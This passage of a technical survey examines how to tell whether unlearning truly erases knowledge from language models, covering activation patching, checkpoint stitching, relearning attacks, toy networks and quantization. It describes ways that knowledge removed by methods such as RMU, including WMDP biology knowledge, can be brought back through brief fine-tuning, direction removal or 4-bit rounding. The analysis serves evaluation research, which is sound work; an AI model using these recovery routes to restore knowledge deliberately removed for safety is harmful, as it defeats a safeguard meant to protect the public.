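The first stage, which produced the falls listed earlier for the "historical fiction" question, copies the residual stream from a retain-only model. Let s be the original model's log-probability for the right answer, averaged over the answer's tokens, and let s_ret(l) be the same quantity after a copy at layer l. The fall

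Δ₁(l) = s − s_ret(l)

is the baseline for layer l. In the second stage, the copied states come from the unlearned model:

Δ₂(l) = s − s_unl(l).

If unlearning removed the fact as thoroughly as never training on it, Δ₂ should equal Δ₁. If the unlearned model's states still carry the fact, the original model's later layers can use them and Δ₂ should be near zero. The ratio Δ₂/Δ₁, cut off below 0 and above 1, is the share that has gone at that layer. Lee and colleagues drop layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less and average the rest, weighted by Δ₁:

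UDS = Σ Δ₁(l) · ratio(l) / Σ Δ₁(l).

Take a model with just two layers that count. Suppose that the retain-only states lower the log-probability by 2.0 at one layer and 1.0 at the next, while the unlearned states lower it by 0.5 and 0.8. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, and the score is

(2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.8) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 1.3 / 3.0 ≈ 0.43.

An unweighted average would have been 0.53. The weighting pulls the score toward the layer where the fact makes the larger difference, which is usually a late layer.

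Lee and colleagues tested a model on the "historical fiction" question after it had been trained to make "I don't know" more likely than the right answer. They compared their measure with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to show which words are already likely at that point.

| Layer | Fall with the unlearned model's states (Δ₂) | Share erased, by patching | Share erased, by logit lens |
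|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 (last) | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Overall erasure was 0.80 when measured with the logit lens and 0.21 when measured with patching. Lee and colleagues think unlearning rotated or distorted the middle-layer states so that a fixed output matrix could no longer decode them, but the remaining layers of the original model could. The two methods agree at the last layer, after which there are no more layers to decode the state.

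The score can also differ widely between facts. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes/no questions and under 0.05 on names, book titles and other kinds of answer. Only 21 of the 361 questions were yes/no, but an average over the whole forget set (0.08) would still hide the difference.

#### How well the score works

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other measures on TOFU, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama. They first checked how well each measure separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. UDS did best, with a 97 percent chance of ranking a random pair of models correctly. The truth ratio reached 95 percent and the logit lens 93. They then took 150 models unlearned by eight methods, stored them in 4-bit precision or fine-tuned them on the forget set for one epoch, and checked how stable each measure was. UDS again had the best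 overall result. Its scores also roughly matched the share of the forget set left out of training. A model trained without a tenth of the set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50.

However, none of the 60 models in the first test had been through unlearning. They had either learned the facts or never seen them, so the test shows that UDS detects knowledge, but not that it can distinguish erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge. There is a case in which it should fail. Suppose that an unlearned model still links Varjola to Turku in its early MLPs, at the tokens of her name, but its attention no longer carries "Turku" to the end of the question. In the early layers, the fact hasn't reached the answer position in any model, so Δ₁ is small and those layers drop out. In the later layers, the unlearned model's states lack "Turku" just as the retain-only model's do, so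 the ratio is close to 1. The model would receive a score near 1 even though it still stores the fact.

The results for RMU suggest that this concern matters in practice. In a comparison of one chosen configuration per method, RMU scored 0.67, NPO 0.62 and gradient difference 0.52. RMU therefore erased the most by this measure, although RMU models recovered the most when Chen and colleagues attacked separate runs with fine-tuning. UDS probably shares the weakness of the audit by Goel and colleagues, in that even the original model's later layers can't decode what RMU has scrambled. A high UDS is thus only weak evidence that a fact is gone, though a low one is good evidence that it survives.

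The score also needs a retain-only model. Lee and colleagues tried omitting it by running only the second stage and averaging Δ₂ over all layers and questions. The ranking of the 150 models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.994), so a developer could still use the method to choose between two unlearning runs. But the average would have no fixed scale. An average fall of 0.3 could mean nearly complete erasure for a fact that contributes little to the original model's prediction and very little erasure for one that contributes a lot. Even the full score can't detect when unlearning has gone too far, because the cut-off at 1 gives a badly damaged model the same score as a perfectly unlearned one.

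### Stitching two checkpoints together

RMU and ELM change only a few known layers, which makes them useful for testing whether a sweep finds the right layers. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, ran a sweep on three publicly released versions of Zephyr-7B from which RMU, ELM or SimNPO had removed the biology knowledge tested by WMDP. They copied the original Zephyr's residual stream into the unlearned model at every token position, which they call *stitching*. A stitch after layer 10 is equivalent to running the original's first ten layers followed by the unlearned model's other 22. They took the answer letter with the highest probability as each model's answer.

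Accuracy recovered at different depths for the three methods. Counting layers from 1, RMU changed layers 6 to 8. A stitch after layer 6 restored accuracy to the original model's level, even though the altered layers 7 and 8 still ran afterwards. ELM changed layers 5 to 8, and its accuracy rose gradually until the stitch covered nearly all of them. SimNPO trained the whole network, and its accuracy returned to the original model's level between layers 11 and 13. MMLU scores stayed roughly flat.

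For RMU, the sweep correctly identified the lowest altered layer, but an investigator relying on the sweep alone might conclude that layers 7 and 8 were unaltered. Sharma and Trivedi caution against such inferences. A recovery at layer l could mean that all the relevant changes are at or below l, or that there are also changes above l that cannot suppress the answer once those layers receive the original model's states. To distinguish these cases, they also put unlearned layers into the original model. The next table gives accuracy on all 1,273 biology questions, on which the original model scored 0.65.

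| Unlearned model and its accuracy | After putting in original layers | Original model's accuracy after putting in unlearned layers |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, 0.30 | layer 6 alone: 0.63; layer 7 alone: 0.62; layer 8 alone: 0.47 | any one layer: 0.64 to 0.66; layers 6–8: 0.30 |
| ELM, 0.24 | layers 6–7: 0.60; layers 7–8: 0.64 | any one layer: 0.62 to 0.65; layers 6–8: 0.24 |
| SimNPO, 0.46 | best single layer: 0.55; best four: 0.62; eight, starting at any layer from 6 to 11: 0.62 to 0.64 | eight layers: 0.57 at the lowest |

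Restoring layer 6 or layer 7 alone almost completely repairs the RMU model, and restoring layer 8 alone repairs about half the damage. Yet inserting any single unlearned layer into the original model has no noticeable effect; all three are needed to cause the forgetting. This is expected when suppressing an answer requires several changes together. RMU trained the three layers together, and each probably depends on the distorted input from the one before.

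Layers 6 to 8 produce the block jointly, and disturbing it in one place is usually enough to break it. An investigator who restored only layer 7 might therefore conclude that the block is located there, but restoring only layer 6 would have supported the same conclusion about layer 6. The block's fragility may also help explain why fine-tuning an RMU model on five samples from the retain set could restore most of its accuracy.

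SimNPO's change is much more spread out. Running the original model's lower layers with the unlearned model's upper ones undoes the forgetting by layer 13, but the reverse arrangement reproduces it only when the unlearned layers reach up to about layer 16. The two tests give different boundaries, and no narrow window of unlearned layers reproduces the forgetting at all, so there may be no single place for a developer to edit. SimNPO's pattern is also harder to interpret because SimNPO caused less forgetting, with a gap to the original model of only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for RMU.

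### When the donor supplies the answer

To test whether the original model's activations had supplied the answers, Sharma and Trivedi shuffled the answer options in the questions they gave that model, but not in those they gave the unlearned model. The right answer might be option B for the unlearned model but option D for the original. They then stitched the original's activations into the unlearned model and looked at which letter it chose.

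The stitched model chose D. With a stitch after layer 6 of the RMU model, 61 percent of answers were correct for the version of the question given to the original model, and 13 percent for the version given to the unlearned model. Results for ELM and SimNPO were nearly the same. Copying activations from only the last token position, or the last five, left RMU and ELM at their unlearned accuracy. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the answer recovered by a full stitch comes from the original model's activations.

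The control shows that the recovered answers depend on the donor, but it is less clear how much of the answer the donor had already computed. A full stitch replaces the activations at every position, so the later layers never receive the unlearned model's version of the question. They would still choose D if the donor had passed on only a clear representation of its own question and they had recalled the relevant fact themselves. That seems likely at layer 6 of 32, where a model has probably encoded the question but not yet selected a letter. In the RMU and ELM models, all layers above layer 8 have the original model's weights, so they can presumably still do what they did before. The same argument doesn't apply to SimNPO, whose later layers all went through unlearning.

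In later layers, the donor's activations can supply all the knowledge needed for the answer. *TULIP* (2026) found that even a model that had never seen the forgotten data could complete the answer from states patched in after a certain depth. A successful patch in the upper layers is therefore no evidence that the receiving model retains the knowledge.

The alternative is to test a model without a donor. Sharma and Trivedi trained linear probes on each model's own activations to predict the right letter. The probes reached 67 percent on the original, 53 on SimNPO, 33 on RMU and 32 on ELM, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They also removed one direction from the RMU model's activations, which they computed from that model alone as the difference between its average states on WMDP and MMLU questions. Accuracy rose from 31 to 49 percent, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.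 The gain closed about half the gap to the original model and cannot have come from another model. Some of what the stitch recovered from the RMU model was therefore residual knowledge, although the stitch alone could not have shown how much.

The donor is also a problem in Jang and Lee's experiments on image classifiers, which tested twelve unlearning methods. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on a large collection of images, to recognize ten classes. They made it forget one of them, such as birds, and then restored features of that class in layers 8, 9 or 10. To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature tied to birds, with value h_orig in the original model and h_unl in the unlearned one, they set

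h = h_unl + 10 · (h_orig − h_unl).

With most of the methods that had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, the model now recognized the class again. With three of them, it classified all or nearly all of the birds correctly at all three layers. Jang and Lee take this as evidence that these methods suppress a class without deleting it.

Their own baseline makes that hard to accept as a finding about unlearning. Restoration raised bird accuracy from 0 to between 96 and 100 percent even in the retain-only model, which was retrained from the pretrained checkpoint without any bird images. Jang and Lee explain that useful features from pretraining had survived, which is plausible because the broad pretraining collection would have included a good deal of information about birds. But the restoration also added bird features from the original model and greatly exaggerated them. A feature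 at 1.0 in the original and 0.2 in the unlearned model would end up at 8.2. Since the retain-only model also recovers almost fully, near-perfect recovery is not evidence that a method left behind anything from the forgotten training images.

One method, EU-K, stayed at 0 percent in every layer on both datasets, and Jang and Lee count it as effective deletion. But EU-K resets some of the model's layers and retrains them without the class, so those layers may be unable to use bird features even when the features are present. The result could therefore reflect a lost readout as easily as a lost representation. One could distinguish these by checking whether the class's features are still active in the EU-K model's own layers before anything is restored.

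## Reading the changes made by relearning

Patching uses a donor model that could supply the answer. Relearning does not, although the training text might still supply it. Relearning also produces a third set of weights, which an investigator can compare with the original and unlearned weights to work out which changes brought the answer back.

### Comparing three sets of weights

The original model's weights are θ₀, the unlearned model's are θᵤ, and the weights after relearning are θᵣ. The attack's change is θᵣ − θᵤ, and adding θ₀ − θᵤ instead would undo the unlearning exactly. Ranking layers by how far the attack moved them can mislead, because Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the step for each weight, so in a short run weights with tiny gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones. It is safer to add the attack's change to one layer of the unlearned model at a time and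 see which layers bring back "Turku". Adding the change to every layer but one then shows whether the recovery needs the omitted layer.

A developer who kept the original model can compute θ₀ − θᵤ without an attack. However, unlearning may change many weights that have little to do with the fact, and relearning can help narrow down which changes were hiding it.

The same comparison works on activations. The investigator runs all three models on the same texts, records the residual stream after each layer, and measures how far the unlearned and relearned models are from the original. The lowest layer where the unlearned model differs from the original is where unlearning first took effect on those texts. When the relearned model moves back toward the original in higher layers, the change is harder to interpret, because a repair in layer 6, for example, also brings the activations in later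 layers closer to the original. Repeating the measurement on retain-set and unrelated texts shows whether the changes are specific to the forgotten knowledge.

An investigator can also restrict where relearning happens:

1. Freeze everything except a few neighbouring layers, say 5 to 8, and fine-tune the unlearned model.
2. Test it on forgotten facts that the training text doesn't imply.
3. Repeat for other groups of layers, with the same data and a learning rate tuned for each group.
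4. Reverse the test by freezing only layers 5 to 8 and letting the rest change.

If the facts return in the first test, changing layers 5 to 8 is enough to recover them. The block may still be elsewhere, because a layer can learn to cancel the effect of a change in another layer. If the facts don't return in the reversed test, recovering them requires changing layers 5 to 8, at least with that data and number of steps. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays in its lower half and made it forget them in its upper half. That model would be a good test of the method because the location of the block is known.

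### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu and colleagues produced the early result in this area, and their experiments supplied the "Le Petit Sultan" example. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on TOFU and used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of its authors. Their relearning text mentioned only one book by each author, and they tested the model on the titles of the others. They counted only exact titles, so "The Whispering Heart" failed when the right answer was "The Whisper of Hearts".

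On a model unlearned for 30 steps, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 30 steps of fine-tuning, 30 percent after 48, and 20 percent after 60. The success rate rose above 70 percent with lighter unlearning. The same fine-tuning recovered no titles from a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never been trained on TOFU, so the titles did not come from the relearning text.

With longer training, held-back answers became less accurate, and the weight change came to include overfitting as well as recovery. The model that had answered "Le Petit Sultan" at step 30 answered "Promise by the River Algiers" after 48 steps, echoing "Promise by the Seine", the title in its training text. An investigator who wants to read the weights should therefore save checkpoints often and analyse the one with the most accurate held-back answers.

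Hu and colleagues also tested a simpler case. They made Llama-2-7B memorize lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, and then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. The relearning text was the same lists cut off after "Anthony", and it did not contain "Mark". As "Anthony" became more likely again, "Mark" also became more likely to follow it. This effect was stronger when the pair had occurred more often in the original lists. After 17 steps of relearning, the model produced the pair for every test prompt if it had occurred seven times, for 23 percent of prompts if three times, and for none if once.

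The link between the two names had evidently survived unlearning, but not just any change to the weights would recover it. Relearning on English text that ended in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time, while gibberish and Japanese text with the same ending each did so 9 percent of the time.

Hu and colleagues' experiment with RMU comes closer to locating something. Ordinary relearning raised a Zephyr-7B model's multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP from 31 to 48 percent, close to the original 52. Its free-text answers hardly improved, and most still repeated a single token. A GPT-4 judge, scoring from 1 to 10, gave them 2.2 on average, compared with 1.9 before relearning and 5.9 for the original model. When the researchers set the weights of the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before relearning, the free-text score reached 4.8, but multiple-choice accuracy was lower than with ordinary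 relearning, at 40 percent.

The zeroed weights held no information when relearning began, so the better answers must have drawn on other layers or on the relearning text. That text covered the same subjects with the direct answers filtered out, and it may have helped the model sound relevant. Still, the result fits the earlier stitching experiments, in which the layers RMU changed acted as a block and the rest of the model remained usable.

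### Networks with readable weights

In a language model, it is hard to say what a given weight encodes. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using networks with only two layers. Each network decides whether an input of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈) or …

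Each bracket is a *clause*, which stands in for a fact. Earlier research found that such networks encode the clauses in their first-layer weights. A "positive" neuron has large weights on the variables of one or more clauses and pushes the output toward yes when a clause is satisfied. "Negative" neurons push the output toward no to prevent false alarms from stray variables. An investigator can therefore look up the weights that encode a given clause.

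Kodama and colleagues made the networks forget one or two clauses while still recognizing the others. They used three methods:

- gradient ascent on the target clause;
- a *task vector*, which means fine-tuning a copy of the network to strengthen the target clause and then subtracting the resulting weight change from the original;
- distillation, in which a new network starts from random weights and learns to imitate the original on data without the target clause.

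The distilled network is close to a retain-only model. The researchers then fine-tuned each network for up to 60 steps and counted the clause as recovered when the network recognized 80 percent of the inputs that satisfied it. The table shows how often networks recovered the clause, and the median number of steps they took, for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

| Erasure method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned on the other clauses only |
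|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% (7 steps) | 100% (9 steps) | 46% (37 steps) |
| Task vector | 100% (10 steps) | 100% (10 steps) | 83% (14 steps) |
| Distillation | 100% (17 steps) | 0% | 0% |

Fine-tuning on the other clauses often restored the erased one, but not in the distilled networks. When the clauses shared variables, recovery rose to 83 percent after gradient ascent and 100 percent after the task vector, compared with 6 percent in the distilled networks. The criterion counts only correct yes answers, so a network could also meet it by answering yes more often overall. The distilled networks' failure to recover on the same data makes this explanation less likely, but false-positive rates would test it more directly.

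The first column shows why relearning with the forgotten data itself can mislead. The distilled networks had never learned the clause, yet they learned it within 17 steps, not much later than the networks that had only been made to suppress it.

#### The parallel fraction

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why training on the other clauses recovered the erased ones. Erasure by gradient ascent or a task vector had barely changed the direction of the weights that encode the clauses, so almost any small disturbance might have undone it. Alternatively, training on the other clauses might have pushed the weights back toward their values before erasure, because the clauses rely on some of the same features.

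To decide between them, they took the weights from one neuron to the variables of one clause and compared two changes:

d₀ = original weights − erased weights

d_f = relearned weights − erased weights

They split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part perpendicular to it. The *parallel fraction* is the length of the parallel part divided by the length of d_f, and it measures how much of the relearning lies along the line of the erasure. If relearning were random drift, the fraction would average about 0.42 for clauses of four variables, the smallest size they used, and about 0.29 for clauses of eight, the largest.

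The measured values were much higher. After task-vector erasure and fine-tuning on the other clauses, the averages were between 0.96 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, they were 0.98 or 0.99 for the erased clause and between 0.77 and 0.99 for the others. Values this close to 1 are hard to explain as drift. They would also be useful to an auditor who doesn't have the original model, because if relearning retraces the erasure, the attack's change gives the direction of θ₀ − θᵤ.

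However, the fraction leaves out two things that matter. Suppose that d₀ is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and d_f is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0). The parallel part has length 0.15 and d_f has length 0.173, so the fraction is 0.87. It would also be 0.87 if every number in d_f were negative and the weights were moving further from the original. It doesn't show how far the weights have returned, either. A signed measure of progress would show both:

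progress = (d_f · d₀) / (d₀ · d₀).

This gives 0.375 in the first case and −0.375 in the second. A value of 1 would mean the weights had moved all the way back along that line.

Random drift may also be too weak a baseline. All the variables in a clause have the same role, so erasure and fine-tuning might each tend to raise or lower their weights together. The two changes would then be nearly parallel, whatever caused them. One could test this by applying the same fine-tuning to networks that never underwent erasure and comparing their weight changes with the same d₀.

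The results are less encouraging for finding the erased clause. In the gradient-ascent networks, fine-tuning on the other clauses moved the erased clause's weights about as far as the others', by 0.10 to 0.12 compared with 0.09 to 0.11. Fine-tuning on all the clauses gave a clearer contrast, with 0.12 to 0.14 for the erased clause and 0.05 to 0.08 for the others. But that data included the erased clause, so the attack may have taught it again, and the clearer contrast may be less reliable evidence of where the knowledge was.

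### Which representations move back

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared the activations of original, unlearned and relearned language models. Many of their experiments put Yi-6B through up to 100 unlearning requests in a row, on abstracts of scientific papers and code from GitHub. They used several measures:

- *PCA distance.* Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. At each layer, they took the original model's two leading directions and measured how far the average activation had moved along each. If the movements at layer l are p(l) and q(l), the distance at that layer is √(p(l)² + q(l)²), and the mean PCA distance is the average over all layers. They also measured the angle by which the leading direction had turned.
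- *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA). This compares how similar the texts are to one another inside each model. If K and M are the centred tables of pairwise similarities in the two models, CKA is tr(KM) / √(tr(K²) · tr(M²)), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. It equals 1 when the two tables match up to scale, even if one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's.
- *Fisher information.* For each weight w, this is the average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)², the squared sensitivity of the model's log-probability to that weight.

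They call forgetting *reversible* if brief fine-tuning almost restores performance on the forget set, and *catastrophic* if performance on retained data has collapsed too. A single unlearning request usually caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. They dipped slightly in the earliest and last layers, but relearning removed these dips. The next table shows the results after 100 requests with gradient ascent at three learning rates. The original model's accuracy was 78.9 percent on the forget set and 65.5 percent on the retain set.

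| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Retain-set accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Mean PCA distance, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

Before relearning, accuracy had collapsed at all three rates. PCA distance already distinguished the model unlearned at the highest rate, which was the only one that failed to recover. CKA and Fisher information followed the same pattern. Aggressive unlearning left the activations poorly aligned with those of the original model and made the predictions less sensitive to the weights, and relearning reversed neither change.

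The recoveries in the table are weak evidence of residual knowledge because Xu and colleagues relearned on the forget set itself. They also tried other data on another Yi-6B model, whose accuracy had fallen to zero after gradient ascent. Training on a tenth of the forget set restored accuracy to 67 percent. The same amount of retain-set or unrelated text had almost no effect, but ten times as much restored accuracy to 76 percent with retain-set text and 66 percent with unrelated text. However, forgetting was catastrophic in these models, so the other text may have just repaired their general language ability, as in the collapsed models described earlier.

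No single distance separates reversible from irreversible forgetting in every case. One Llama-3-8B-Instruct model unlearned with gradient ascent had a distance of 2.6 and recovered from 0 to 77 percent. Another, unlearned with NPO, had a distance of only 1.3 but recovered from 21 to 44 percent. An average over two directions per layer is also a coarse measure for a fact like Varjola's birthplace, which probably accounts for very little of the variation in a model's activations.

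Xu and colleagues compared relearning with other attacks on a Yi-6B model whose forget-set accuracy was zero. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, paraphrasing the prompts, adding a jailbreak prefix and giving five worked examples all left accuracy at or below 0.03 percent. Relearning raised it to 78.2 percent and cut the PCA distance from 31.7 to 1.0. They conclude that only attacks that update the weights substantially can reverse catastrophic forgetting. Their comparison covers one model and one unlearning method, and a model that has collapsed this far may be unable to use any prompt. The comparison therefore doesn't show that prompts and quantization are poor probes of a model that still works.

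Developers want irreversible forgetting without wider damage, but this was rare. The closest case used WAGLE, a method that updates only the weights estimated to be most influential. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and rose only to 31.5 percent after relearning on unrelated text. Retain-set accuracy also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 percent, so the damage extended beyond the forget set. Xu and colleagues call the result "seemingly irreversible", but they did not attack this model with the forget set, a tenth of which was enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

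### Limiting where the model can change

If unlearning can change only the last few layers, earlier storage has to survive. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied what happens when this restriction is lifted, in a network small enough to trace each feature. The network takes 16 input features, most of them absent at any one time, compresses them into four numbers, and reconstructs all 16:

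h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

E is the encoder, U contains the output weights, and b contains one bias per output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions in the four-number space, so a linear edit that removes B's direction also removes A's.

Samanta and colleagues trained the network to keep its B output near zero while still reconstructing the other features. They then restored only one number, B's output bias, to its value before the suppression. They measured the result with AUROC, the chance that the B output is higher for a random input that contains B than for one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table gives averages over 30 networks.

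| Stage | AUROC for B |
|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.853 |
| After suppression with the encoder frozen | 0.504 |
| Bias restored, encoder frozen during suppression | 0.820 |
| Bias restored, encoder trained during suppression | 0.501 |

With the encoder frozen, the network still held B by construction, but a low bias pushed most of B's signal below zero. Restoring the bias recovered the signal. When suppression could also change the encoder, the length of B's encoder vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias did not recover the signal.

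Surprisingly, the penalty on the B output was not needed to shrink B's encoder vector. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs after the suppression, the vector still shrank to 0.0025. It kept its full length if they set B to zero in the training inputs, and training B's output alone left it at 0.176. Their explanation is that B interferes with the other features, which share the same four numbers. If v is B's encoder vector, σ² is B's variance, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how strongly each direction disturbs the other outputs, then their reconstruction loss is

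L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) · vᵀHv.

The last term is never negative, so training the other outputs tends to shrink the parts of v that disturb them. The formula assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the rest of the network stays fixed. But a fact in a language model may well help predict retained text, in which case training on the retain set could preserve it.

Even the shrunken feature was still partly present. A nonlinear classifier reading the four hidden numbers detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, although adding a little noise reduced this to chance. A failed attempt at recovery that changes only one parameter therefore does not prove that the feature was erased.

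In another of their interventions, replacing ReLU with the absolute value of its input raised the B output, but raised it more when B was absent, and the AUROC fell to 0.159. A larger output after relearning can be misleading in the same way. If a model starts answering "Turku" for every author with a Finnish name, the attack hasn't recovered Varjola's birthplace.

Samanta and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. The network is tiny, the forgotten item is a known input feature, and restoring the bias requires an earlier checkpoint. They don't claim that language models behave the same way. Their experiments also vary which parts of the network suppression can change, whereas a layer-freezing test varies which parts the attack can change. Their study is still relevant to such a test because the same repair can succeed or fail depending on which weights unlearning could change. An investigator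 should know which weights those were before interpreting a failed recovery.

### Recovering knowledge or rebuilding it

A more basic objection to locating knowledge by the changes relearning makes is that fine-tuning changes whatever weights make the right answer more likely, and these may not be the ones that held the answer before. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) found evidence that knowledge had moved in this way in three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, which they had trained to label the names of people, places and organizations in text.

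Researchers ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names than to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of its labels, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. When the researchers ranked the neurons again after this retraining, the largest share of those most responsive to place names was in an earlier layer, rather than in the last layer as it had been before pruning.

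| Model and layer | Share of the most responsive neurons before pruning | Share after pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, layer 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% |
| DistilBERT, layer 6 (last) | 22.1% | 9.0% |
| DistilGPT2, layer 5 | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| DistilGPT2, layer 6 (last) | 25.8% | 7.8% |

In GPT-2, the responsive neurons ended up spread about evenly across most layers. Neurons that came to represent place names tended to have represented something similar before, though Lo and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this link. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well. Removing that neuron to get rid of place names would also damage its older function.

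A developer would be wrong to conclude from the retrained DistilBERT that the knowledge had survived in layer 4. Much of what layer 4 now contributes may have arisen during retraining, so layer 4 of the pruned model may hold little for an edit to remove.

However, the experiment is an extreme case, because the retraining data contained labelled place names, so the models could learn the concept afresh, and because pruning half the neurons does far more damage than most unlearning. The ranking is also a doubtful guide to where a model keeps a concept. In DistilGPT2, pruning the top-ranked neurons lowered the overall F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number at random lowered it to 0.219. Because the ranking is relative, a fall in one layer's share always appears as a rise elsewhere.

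The study by Kodama and colleagues suggests when each outcome is likely. Their lightly edited networks kept most of the old encoding, and relearning mostly moved the weights along the line of the erasure. Their distilled networks had no old encoding, so they could learn the clause only from examples of it. Relearning is therefore most informative when the attack data leave out the answer and the weights move back toward their original values. If the important changes are in weights that unlearning barely altered, the attack may have built a new path.

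Running the same attack on a retain-only model, which already serves as a control for the success rate, can also help locate the remaining knowledge. Layers that matter equally in both models probably reflect how fine-tuning adapts a network to that kind of text. Layers that matter only in the unlearned model are better candidates for where the knowledge is stored or where access to it is blocked.

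## What quantization reveals about the size of the edit

Relearning needs training text, which may hint at the forgotten answer. Quantization can work without any text. It stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and developers often apply it before deployment. The simplest kind, *round-to-nearest*, computes the new weights using only the old ones. If an unlearned model starts reproducing a forgotten passage after this rounding, the information was already in its weights.

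### How rounding undoes an edit

A quantizer takes a block of weights and replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹.

N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block. Suppose the weights in a block run from −0.8 to 0.8. The step is then 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits. Two small edits fare differently:

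| Original → edited weight | After rounding to 4 bits | After rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.41875 → 0.43125 |
| 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.4 → 0.5 | 0.4375 → 0.4625 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that most unlearning edits, like the change from 0.42 to 0.43, are too small to survive rounding to 4 bits. Popular benchmarks use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of Llama 3 8B, and most methods also keep the model's behaviour on the retain set close to what it was. The weights change so little that most of them round to the same values as the original weights. The quantized unlearned model then behaves like the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

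A change smaller than the quantization step Δ can survive rounding, although the paper says it must exceed Δ to register. The edit from 0.44 to 0.46 is only a fifth of a step, but it survives because it crosses a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly within the rounding intervals, a change of size δ, smaller than Δ, has a δ/Δ chance of crossing a boundary. A weight that crosses moves by a full Δ, so the average change after rounding is still δ. Rounding therefore concentrates a small edit in a few weights and adds errors, usually much larger than the edit, to nearly all the weights. If the knowledge returns after quantization, too little of the edit may have been left, or the errors may have disrupted a delicate mechanism that was blocking the knowledge.

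### The first demonstration

Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, each alone and with one of two terms that protect the retain set. One term is ordinary training on that set, and the other, the KL penalty, penalizes the model when its predictions on the set drift from the original model's. In the books half of MUSE, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

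| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retain-only | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report that, for gradient ascent with the KL penalty, quantization raised the share of original knowledge kept from 13 percent to about 89 percent. The 89 percent appears to be relative to the quantized original (75.6 / 85.3), which had also lost some of the text. Relative to the full-precision original, it would be 76 percent. Quantization hardly changed the retain-only model's results, so it doesn't make a model better at guessing the novels. Across all the methods with a retain-set term, quantization raised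 the average share of knowledge kept from 21 to 83 percent.

Quantization also raised the same model's score on retain-set questions from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original model's 50.5. It undid the unintended damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep, along with the forgetting, as one would expect if the rounded weights were close to the original model's.

Quantizing to 8 bits recovered almost none of the unlearned knowledge. At 4 bits, two more elaborate quantizers, GPTQ and AWQ, gave about the same results on news articles as plain rounding, even though they use sample text to reduce quantization errors. The researchers did not test 2-bit quantization because it damages models too much.

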